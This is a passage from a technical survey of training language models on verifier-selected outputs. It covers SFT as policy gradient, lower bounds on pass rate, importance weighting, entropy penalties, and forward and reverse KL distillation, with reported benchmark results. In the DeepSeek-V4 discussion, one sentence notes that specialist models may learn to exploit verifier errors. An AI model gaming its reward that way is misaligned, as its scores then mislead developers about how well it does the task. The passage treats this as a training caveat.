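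Maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate $p$, rather than $p$ itself, multiplies each prompt's gradient by $1/p$. This factor is 100 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 and 1.1 for one with a pass rate of 0.9. Limited sampling weakens the effect because a prompt with no accepted output contributes nothing. With $k$ samples per prompt, the expected factor is $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$, which is only 7.7 for the harder prompt when $k=8$. When $k=1$, the expected factor is 1 for every prompt, so the two objectives are the same.

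Rejected outputs do not appear in either formula. On fresh samples, however, raising the probability of accepted outputs has the same average effect as lowering that of rejected ones. This is because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make it less noisy. At a pass rate of 0.99, plain fine-tuning still gives every accepted output a weight of 1, although the model has almost nothing left to learn. With a baseline of 0.99, accepted outputs get a weight of 0.01 and the rare rejected output gets −0.99.

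*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a constant weight of 1 and a baseline of zero. For data that contain only correct outputs, the paper proposes replacing GRPO's group average with a weight on each example, equal to 1 minus the model's current probability of success on that prompt. This shifts training away from prompts the model already answers well.

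### A lower bound for stored samples

Most fine-tuning takes many steps on a stored set of outputs. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current model, so the argument above no longer applies exactly. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on filtered data still maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. With pass-fail verdicts, that objective is the pass rate.

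Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the derivation step by step. It begins by rewriting the trained model's pass rate as an average over the generator $\pi$ that produced the stored samples:

$$p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,V(x,y)\right].$$

For every positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$. Setting $u$ equal to the ratio of the two probabilities gives

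$$p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;p(x)\Big(1+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{+}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{+}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the generator's pass rate. Only the middle term depends on the model in training, and it is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the loss therefore raises the bound. The factor $p(x)$ is the weight that each prompt gets when a developer pools all accepted outputs.

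Zhu and colleagues drop the constant terms from their final statement, which doesn't affect optimization. But the bound's guarantee depends on those terms, because without them the right-hand side is never positive and the inequality holds for any model.

With the constants kept, the bound in the example equals the true pass rate of 0.25 before training. It guarantees only 0.57 for the close imitation in the table, where the true rate is 0.90, and 0.60 for exact imitation, where the true rate is 1. The bound becomes loose because $1+\log u$ equals $u$ only at $u=1$, when the model gives an output the same probability as the generator did. After exact imitation, both methods are four times as likely as before, so $u=4$, but $1+\log u$ is only 2.39.

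For a single prompt, the simpler bound $e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is always at least as tight as the Qin-Springenberg bound, and it reaches 1 at exact imitation. But the Qin-Springenberg bound can be summed over prompts with their pooled weights, so it applies to the most common way of building a training set.

The looseness of the bound also affects the gradient. To follow the gradient of the pass rate on stored samples, training would have to weight each accepted output by its current ratio $u$. SFT gives every accepted output a weight of 1, so it keeps pulling the model back towards the generator's proportions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* similarly argues that without negative examples, training tends to keep the model near the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. Leaving out negative examples also makes training stable, because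 the log-probability of an accepted output cannot rise above zero, whereas training that pushes rejected outputs down can continue without limit and ruin the model.

### What importance weighting repairs

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with a second distribution $q$. They rewrite the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi$ as $(q/\pi)(\pi_\theta/q)$ and apply the same inequality only to the second factor. The resulting loss weights each accepted output by $q(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$. If $q$ is a frozen copy of the current model, the bound is exact at that point and its gradient equals that of the pass rate. In the example, the loss would no longer favour a 4:1 ratio between A and B.

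The weights can vary widely because the ratio for a whole output is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the output's weight rises to about 21,000, so a few examples can dominate training. Qin and Springenberg's method, iw-SFT, therefore limits the weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reproduced the method with a range of 0.2 to 1.8, following the original settings. Even with importance weighting, rejected outputs have no influence on training, and neither do outputs that the verifier would accept but nobody sampled.

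Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, or 20 of its 30 problems. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found weaker results. On mathematics, with training on stored samples, iw-SFT averaged 31.86 against 30.28 for plain SFT, and in some other settings it did worse than plain SFT. That paper was promoting a competing method, but its results are consistent with a correction that is theoretically correct but noisy in practice.

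The competing method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), starts from the SFT gradient written as an average over the model's own samples, as in reinforcement learning (*GFT*, 2026). In this form, the demonstrated output has an implied reward of one divided by its current probability, and all other outputs have a reward of zero. A demonstrated output with probability 0.001 thus has a reward of 1,000. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the division. In effect, it maximizes the probability of the demonstrated token instead of the logarithm of that probability.

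Zhu and colleagues found that DFT helps in some subjects and hurts in others. With 10,000 training examples in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.6% before training, 16.7% after SFT and 27.8% after DFT. On medical questions, the older LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised DFT to 28.8% in mathematics and 42.0% in medicine, but did little or nothing for plain SFT. A plausible explanation is that DFT works when the model already gives the demonstrated tokens a reasonable probability. Medical facts that the model hasn't learned start with low probabilities, so DFT gives them almost no weight.

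### Filtering compared with REINFORCE and GRPO

RAFT discards rejected outputs and GRPO learns from them, so the comparison of the two by Xiong and colleagues gives some measure of how useful the rejected outputs are. The comparison also covered REINFORCE and a second, smaller model. The prompts came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with answers. Each iteration used new solutions to 1,024 prompts, so every method in the table regularly received samples from a recent version of the model. RAFT++ adds importance weights to RAFT to correct for outdated samples, and uses clipping to limit how far those weights can push an update. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the prompts on which all solutions passed or all failed.

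| Method | Effect of a rejected solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Reward of −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Pushed down if others passed | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Reward of −1 if others passed | 56.4% | 28.5% |

On the Llama model, GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.8 points in average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks, and REINFORCE did worse than plain RAFT even though it used more information. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a signal to justify lowering the probability of a whole solution, most of which may be sound.

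The correction for outdated samples accounts for more of the differences than the rejected solutions do. However, unclipped importance weights gave worse results than no weights, which is consistent with the concern about their variance.

Rejected solutions mattered more late in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as the entropy of its outputs fell, and GRPO overtook it. A model with low entropy produces few new lines of reasoning, which leaves less to select from in later rounds. A wider clipping range, which let RAFT++ raise the probability of unlikely tokens further, kept the entropy higher and improved the later results.

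Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE to how it handles prompts on which every sample fails. REINFORCE lowers the probability of all those samples, while GRPO gives each a weight of zero because none differs from the group's average. When they removed such prompts from REINFORCE training, the reward rose considerably. This explanation seems incomplete, since subtracting the average reward in REINFORCE also gives those prompts zero weight, yet did not raise the reward.

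### From correct data to a correct model

If the verifier makes no errors, a model that matches the conditioned target on every prompt it meets will be correct. Training establishes only that the loss is low on the training prompts. The common argument for imitation, that a model will be correct because it imitates correct data, therefore needs a further assumption connecting the training prompts to new ones.

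One such assumption concerns the demonstrator, the model or person that produced the training outputs. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, restate a guarantee that builds on work by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra from 2024. It considers policies, which are rules that assign each prompt a distribution over outputs. Suppose the demonstrator is always correct and belongs to a known finite set of policies $\Pi$. Choose the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest cross-entropy on $m$ demonstrations, known as the maximum-likelihood choice. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate is at most

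$$\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_y(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)})^2$, between the demonstrator's distribution $P$ and the chosen policy's distribution $Q$. Maximum likelihood makes this distance small. Wrong outputs have $P(y)=0$, so each contributes $Q(y)$ to the sum, and their total probability under $Q$ cannot exceed the distance.

With 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 6,400 demonstrations are enough for an error rate of 1%, regardless of how many correct answers each prompt has. For neural networks, the bound is far too weak to be useful. If $\Pi$ contains every setting of 7 billion weights stored in 32 bits each, the bound requires about 93 trillion demonstrations for the same error rate.

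The assumption is also strong for selected data, where the demonstrator is the conditioned target. For $\Pi$ to contain this target, some setting of the student's weights must never produce a rejected answer on any prompt and must also match the generator's relative probabilities among accepted answers. For difficult problems, this assumes much of what the training is meant to achieve.

### When only the notion of correctness is simple

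Joshi and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a small known set $\mathcal{R}$. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. This suits mathematics, where correctness has a compact definition but the wording of a proof depends on habit.

Maximum likelihood can then fail completely. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains two rules. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both answers are. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which is consistent with both rules. A policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others has the lowest possible loss. If most future prompts are new, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero, however many demonstrations it was trained on. The theorem shows only that some loss-minimizing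 policy fails this way. A policy that answers 0 everywhere has the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor either one.

Shrinking the set of policies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer considers one policy per rule, which picks uniformly among the answers that the rule allows, and there is a single prompt with 20 possible answers. The true rule allows 11 of them and a rival rule allows 10, with one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that common answer. The rival's policy gives it probability 1/10, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the rival's policy, which is right only one time in ten, and more demonstrations only increase that policy's likelihood advantage.

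The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose chooses answers without trying to match the demonstrator's distribution. It keeps a weight for each rule in $\mathcal{R}$, starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Receive a prompt and give the answer that has the largest total weight of rules behind it.
2. See the demonstrator's answer, and set to zero the weight of every rule under which that answer is wrong.
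3. Double the weight of each remaining rule under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its answers were correct. The total weight can't increase, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the doubling adds no more than the zeroing removes. The true rule's weight is never set to zero and doubles at every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 rules, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 1,023 without the doubling step.

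To turn this into a policy for new prompts, Joshi and colleagues run the learner once through the data and answer each new prompt with a randomly chosen intermediate version. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

demonstrations when the demonstrator is always correct, and in general on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the same numerator to come within $\varepsilon$ of an imperfect demonstrator. The obstacle is computation. A direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe them. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

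Their learner sees only demonstrations, whereas a developer who selects training data with a verifier also has the rejected outputs. In the two-answer example, a single rejected 1 would rule out the false rule. The difficulty arises because cross-entropy fine-tuning discards that output before training.

### A wrong model with a lower loss

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, give an example in which every loss-minimizing policy is worse than an available alternative. Each prompt has three possible answers, and the first two are correct. The demonstrator picks one of the correct answers uniformly at random, so its distribution is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The policy class contains the demonstrator and a family of other policies. On each prompt, a policy in this family gives more probability to one of the correct answers, with distribution (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) or (1/8,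 5/8, 1/4). The family includes every possible assignment of these two distributions to prompts.

If each prompt in the training set has only one demonstration, some rival's favourites match all the demonstrations. That rival's loss is $-\ln(5/8)=0.47$ nats per demonstration, while the demonstrator's own policy has a loss of $-\ln(1/2)=0.69$. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects the rival, which answers wrongly a quarter of the time, over the demonstrator's policy, which never does. For any number of demonstrations, this happens with probability above 1/8 if the pool of prompts is large enough, so no fixed sample size is always sufficient.

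The failure is a kind of overfitting. On new prompts, the rival's most likely answers match the demonstrations only half the time, and its average loss is 1.27 nats, well above 0.69. Measuring the loss on held-out prompts would reveal this. The example also depends on having only one demonstration per prompt. With two independent demonstrations per prompt, about half the prompts would show both correct answers, and even the best-matching rival would have an average loss of about 0.87. Maximum likelihood would then select the correct policy once the training set was reasonably large. Keeping several accepted outputs per prompt, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does, would prevent this particular failure.

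### Penalizing entropy

Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose adding the entropy of the model's next-token distribution to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})+\lambda\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<j})\big)\Big].$$

The penalty favours models that concentrate their probability on few tokens. In the three-answer example, the correct policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats and its rivals have 0.90, so it has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.08. The underlying theory penalizes the number of answers with non-zero probability, and training uses entropy as a differentiable substitute. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that a related penalty leads to a low error rate with enough data, provided that the candidate policies have only finitely many different patterns of allowed answers and that every non-zero probability exceeds some minimum.

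The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5 models, with one reference solution per problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems and 300 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 problems from MATH.

| Test | Decoding | Cross-entropy | Best with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Most likely token | 49.1% | 58.2% |
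| GSM8K | Sampled | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP | Most likely token | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| MBPP | Sampled | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH | Most likely token | 42.0% | 47.2% |
| MATH | Sampled | 37.0% | 46.8% |

Gains were about twice as large when sampling at a temperature of 0.8 as when choosing the most likely token. This fits the idea that the penalty removes probability from wrong answers, but the larger gains could also come from lower entropy, which has much the same effect as sampling the original model at a lower temperature. The results with the most likely token are better evidence because a uniform change of temperature wouldn't affect them. The best $\lambda$ on GSM8K was 8, the largest value tested, but on MBPP it was 1, and stronger penalties lost most of the gain.

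A control experiment supports the proposed mechanism. Dhanakshirur and colleagues removed the reasoning from the GSM8K solutions and trained the model to give only the final number, so each problem had one correct output and the penalty should have had nothing to correct. Accuracy stayed close to its starting value of 11.2% for penalties up to 4 and fell to 5.6% at 8.

All these comparisons are between fine-tuned models. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so part of the gain may come from limiting how much training on solutions from other sources degrades their existing behavior.

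### How far the examples apply to large pretrained models

In the counterexamples, a policy can treat each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to answer one usually changes its answers to similar ones. In the two-answer example, a network that had seen 0 a thousand times would almost certainly answer 0 on the next prompt, although the loss would permit 1. Large networks can still memorize individual examples, so shared weights make the failure less likely but don't rule it out.

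Pretraining matters more, because it determines where fine-tuning starts. The counterexamples compare policies by their loss alone, whereas fine-tuning takes small steps from a model that already assigns some answers a higher probability than others. If the model's pass rate is already moderate, it starts close to the conditioned target. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of mathematics and medicine suggests that what the model already knows strongly affects which loss works best, although they used different models for the two subjects. Joshi and colleagues list the value of pretraining as an open question for their approach.

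The positive theory applies to language models no better than the negative theory does. Dhanakshirur and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability in the model. In a language model, that probability is so small that no real data set could be large enough. The theory also suggests using penalties that count unlikely tokens almost as heavily as likely ones. In their experiments, such penalties gave no clear benefit, and one reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 18.8%. The theorem does not fully explain why the ordinary entropy penalty works.

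The gap in the loss itself does carry over. Raising the probability of an accepted output lowers the probability of other outputs, and cross-entropy does not ensure that those are the wrong ones. An entropy penalty is a crude remedy, since it also discourages correct alternatives. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single attempts, where losing alternatives does not lower the score. Xiong and colleagues ran experiments in which each round of training depended on what the model sampled next, and entropy fell rapidly just before progress slowed. A penalty that helps in the final round of fine-tuning could therefore do harm in earlier rounds.

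## Distillation with KL divergence: matching a teacher's probabilities

Cross-entropy fine-tuning trains the student on one token at each position of an accepted output. A developer who can run the teacher, and not only read its text, can get the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Distillation in the narrower sense trains the student to match these probabilities by minimizing a KL divergence. This gives the student much more information per position, but nearly all of it concerns tokens that the verifier never checked.

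### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called the teacher's probabilities soft targets. A hard target contains only the correct class. In their example, an image classifier shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The ratio contains information about which objects look alike, which a hard target omits.

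Such small probabilities barely affect the cross-entropy, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature $T$ of the softmax. If $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ before the softmax, also called its logit, the probabilities are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=2$. The student uses the same raised temperature as the teacher during training and $T=1$ afterwards.

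A higher temperature also shrinks the gradients. The gradient on the student's logit for class $i$ is $(q_i-p_i)/T$, where $q_i$ is the student's probability. At high temperatures, $q_i-p_i$ is also roughly proportional to $1/T$, so the gradient falls as $1/T^2$. For a student whose three logits are equal, the gradient on the logit for the teacher's most likely class has a size of 0.53 at $T=1$, 0.17 at $T=2$ and 0.007 at $T=10$. Multiplying the loss by $T^2$ brings these to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.68. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between soft targets and correct labels when training combines them.

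On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also matched the large network's soft targets at $T=20$. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still recognized 87% of the 3s in the test set. Correcting its bias against that class raised this to 98.6%, although they chose the size of the correction using the test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Soft targets can therefore teach answers, right or wrong, that never appear in the training data.

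### Fine-tuning on teacher text as sampled distillation

For a language model, every prefix $s$, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, poses a classification problem over the whole vocabulary. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the forward KL at one prefix is

$$\sum_v \pi_T(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}.$$

If we draw a single token $v$ from the teacher, $\log\pi_T(v\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$ is an unbiased estimate of this sum. The first term does not depend on the student, so we can drop it, which leaves the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes fine-tuning on a teacher's text as distillation with sampled tokens.

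Soft targets remove the noise of sampling tokens from the teacher without changing the training objective. For the logits above, with the teacher at $T=1$ and a student that gives each of the three tokens probability 1/3, full distillation always puts a gradient of −0.53 on the top logit. Fine-tuning on a sampled token puts −0.67 on it when the teacher draws the top token and +0.33 otherwise. The average is still −0.53, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.34.

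Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought the idea to machine translation. Their word-level version matches the teacher's probabilities along a human translation. Their sequence-level version takes the teacher's distribution over whole translations as its target, with the loss

$$-\sum_y \pi_T(y\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

There are too many possible translations to sum over, so Kim and Rush trained on one per sentence. They found it by beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. They noted that random samples from the teacher would estimate the sum properly, but the beam-search output worked well in practice. On the German data, this output had only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Their best student still scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, than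 a model trained without distillation, when both models took the most likely word at each step.

### What a filter does to soft targets

The equivalence between fine-tuning and distillation holds only if the developer keeps all of the teacher's samples. Once a verifier discards some of them, fine-tuning on the rest estimates the forward KL to the conditioned target $\pi_T^{+}$. Soft targets on the same accepted text still come from the unconditioned teacher. The two differ at every token by a ratio of pass rates,

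$$\pi_T^{+}(v\mid s)=\pi_T(v\mid s)\,\frac{p(s,v)}{p(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the verifier accepts the output if the teacher continues from $s$, and $p(s,v)$ is the same probability after token $v$.

Suppose the teacher is the earlier generator, with probabilities of 0.20 for method A, 0.05 for method B and 0.75 for a wrong answer, and its first token determines the outcome. Fine-tuning on the accepted outputs moves the student towards 0.80, 0.20 and 0. Matching the teacher's probabilities on those same outputs moves the student's first-token probabilities towards 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The verifier doesn't change this target, because every output starts from the same prompt. Filtering affects only later positions, where it removes the continuations of wrong openings. The student would learn to begin wrongly three times in four and would get no training on how to continue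 after a wrong first token.

A verifier judges whole outputs, whereas soft targets train the student on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an accepted output shows that one token at each position can lead to acceptance, but leaves the other 127,999 unchecked. Soft targets can also pass on traits of the teacher that no verifier tests.

An exact correction would multiply each soft target by the ratio $p(s,v)/p(s)$, which requires estimating the pass rate after every candidate token. A remedy that takes less compute is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on accepted text to the distillation loss. Hinton and colleagues did something similar with correct labels. They observed that a small student can't match the soft targets exactly, and that it helps if the student errs toward the right answer.

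The problem is small when the teacher is strong, because the divergence between the teacher and its conditioned version, $-\log p$, is close to zero. Soft targets therefore suit prompts that the teacher nearly always gets right and do the most harm on hard ones.

### Two good methods and room for one

Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but different minima if it can't. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the teacher uses method A for both steps half the time and method B for both the other half. A solution that mixes the methods is wrong. The student is too small to remember its first choice at the second step, so it chooses a method for each step independently. It can reliably use one method for every solution, but if it uses both, it will sometimes mix them within a solution.

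Forward KL is finite only if the student gives some probability to both A-A and B-B, so a student that always picked A would have an infinite forward KL. The student minimizes forward KL by picking A half the time at each step. All four combinations then have probability 1/4, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and half the student's solutions are wrong.

Reverse KL is infinite if the student produces any mixed solution, so the student must use a single method. Always using A also gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and every solution is correct. In real models the teacher's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the penalty for mixed solutions is large instead of infinite, but minimizing reverse KL still favors a single method.

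In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used this argument to bring reverse KL into distilling large language models. They illustrated it by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Reverse KL places the curve on a main peak, while forward KL spreads it over the peaks and the gaps between them.

However, reverse KL does not guarantee that the student learns a correct method. If the teacher used a wrong method 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a student that always used the wrong method would have a lower divergence (0.51 nats) than one that always used the right method (0.92 nats). Filtering the teacher's text beforehand would not help, because reverse KL averages over the student's outputs and uses only the teacher's probabilities for them.

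A verifier can correct this if its verdict on the student's own output acts as a reward. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed maximizing

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]-\alpha\,D,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D$ the divergence from the teacher and $\alpha$ the weight on distillation. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a reward of 1 for acceptance, the right method in the example scores 0.04 and the wrong one −0.26. If $D$ is the reverse KL between whole outputs, this is the KL-penalized reinforcement learning described earlier, with the teacher in place of the starting model and $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A small $\alpha$ therefore brings the ideal solution close to the teacher's conditioned target.

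### Whose text supplies the prefixes

A student trained only on teacher-written text never learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which is also the weakness of behaviour cloning. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by training the student on text it generates itself. At every token of that text, the teacher computes its probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This method, known as on-policy distillation, closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the correcting expert.

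The experiments used T5, an early Google model, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On-policy distillation produced 2.1 times the gain of older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. All the students had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is useful only if the student's text is already reasonably good.

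MiniLLM also trained on student-written text, so many later papers treated reverse KL and student-written prefixes as one method. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, trace the pairing to the chain rule. Splitting the divergence between whole outputs into tokens gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_T}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

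for forward KL, with prefixes from the teacher. For reverse KL it gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

with prefixes from the student. But nothing prevents a developer from computing either divergence on either kind of text, so there are four methods.

| | Teacher-written prefixes | Student-written prefixes |
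|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Fine-tuning on teacher text, with soft targets | DAgger-style correction |
| Reverse KL | Similar to reinforcement learning on stored data | On-policy distillation in its usual form |

At a fixed prefix, gradient descent on the reverse KL is the same as running REINFORCE with a reward of $\log\pi_T(v\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$ for each token $v$ that the student samples. The reward is positive where the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does. A verifier returns one verdict per output, while this reward scores each token. However, the score measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness.

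Most implementations compute each token's update from that token's reward alone. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this update is unbiased for the divergence at a fixed prefix but generally biased for the divergence between whole outputs, because it omits the later log-ratios. If a token leads to a high loss 200 tokens later, that loss is not counted in the token's update. Gu and colleagues included the later terms, but the resulting gradient was so noisy, and favoured short answers so strongly, that they needed several corrections to make training work.

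The direction of the KL also determines how much a student can learn about tokens it rarely produces. Suppose a prefix has two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. Under forward KL, the gradient on that token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, about −0.9. Under reverse KL, each logit's gradient includes the student's own probability as a factor, and here the gradient is about −0.009, roughly a hundred times smaller. Reverse KL is therefore slow to introduce new behaviour and better suited to adjusting how often the student does things it already does.

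### Verifiers and specialist teachers

On-policy distillation can run without a verifier, since the teacher scores every token that the student writes. A developer may still use one to choose the prompts, for instance by dropping those on which the teacher usually fails, or to choose which of the student's attempts the teacher scores. Keeping only accepted attempts discards the positions where the student went wrong and most needs correcting. Even an attempt with a wrong answer may be useful, because it is close to what the student would normally write. However, a developer who keeps the rejected attempts is assuming that the teacher's probabilities are still sensible after a mistake that the teacher would rarely make.

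The verifier often has its largest influence before distillation, during the teacher's training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different domains, each by fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Rules and test cases supplied rewards where answers were easy to check, and a model judged outputs against rubrics where they were not. DeepSeek then trained V4 by on-policy distillation from the specialists, which entirely replaced the mixed stage of reinforcement learning on all domains used for its previous models. The verifiers' verdicts therefore affect the final model only through its teachers' weights, as do any verifier errors the specialists learned to exploit.

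Laboratories disagree about whether to use verifier rewards during distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialist teachers and switches off grading at this stage to keep verifier rewards out of the objective. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain, and the student writes one response per prompt. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a method that, by default, adds the teacher's signal to rewards for correct outcomes. By the argument about the 60/40 teacher, the MiMo approach should be safer where teachers make systematic mistakes, but neither report tests this.

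Memory use also limits these methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists for text and images and computes the reverse KL over the full vocabulary, so the student learns from the teacher's complete distribution at each position. This takes a lot of memory when responses are long. Sampling one token per position takes much less, but it brings back the noise that soft targets were meant to remove.

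### Verified teacher text compared with on-policy distillation

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with selected data in *RL Starts before RL*. They prepared the same student in different ways and then applied identical reinforcement learning, with a verifier that checked final answers. The text experiments used Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, both from Alibaba. A parallel set used the versions of these models that also read images. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks and twenty image benchmarks.

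| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 | 58.83 | 61.68 |
| Fine-tuning on verified teacher responses | 37.75 | 47.48 | 52.90 | 61.33 |
| Reverse KL, student-written prefixes | 37.02 | 59.18 | 60.66 | 63.02 |
| Forward KL, student-written prefixes | – | – | 60.17 | 64.87 |
| Reverse KL, teacher-written prefixes | – | – | 57.09 | 61.90 |
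| Forward KL, teacher-written prefixes | – | – | 56.12 | 59.20 |

On text, fine-tuning on verified responses gave the best model before reinforcement learning but the worst one after it, so choosing a method by the earlier scores would have been a mistake. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 4.4 points lower than a model with no preparation, while the model prepared with on-policy distillation scored 7.3 points higher than that baseline.

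Dong and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the models' outputs, and entropy might explain it. At words that typically mark a turn in the reasoning, the fine-tuned student had an entropy of 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the unprepared student and 1.05 for the distilled one. A student that nearly always writes the same thing gives GRPO fewer prompts with both passes and failures to learn from. The number of problems the students could solve does not explain the gap, because the distilled and unprepared students solved almost the same share at least once in 64 attempts, 80.0% and 80.4%.

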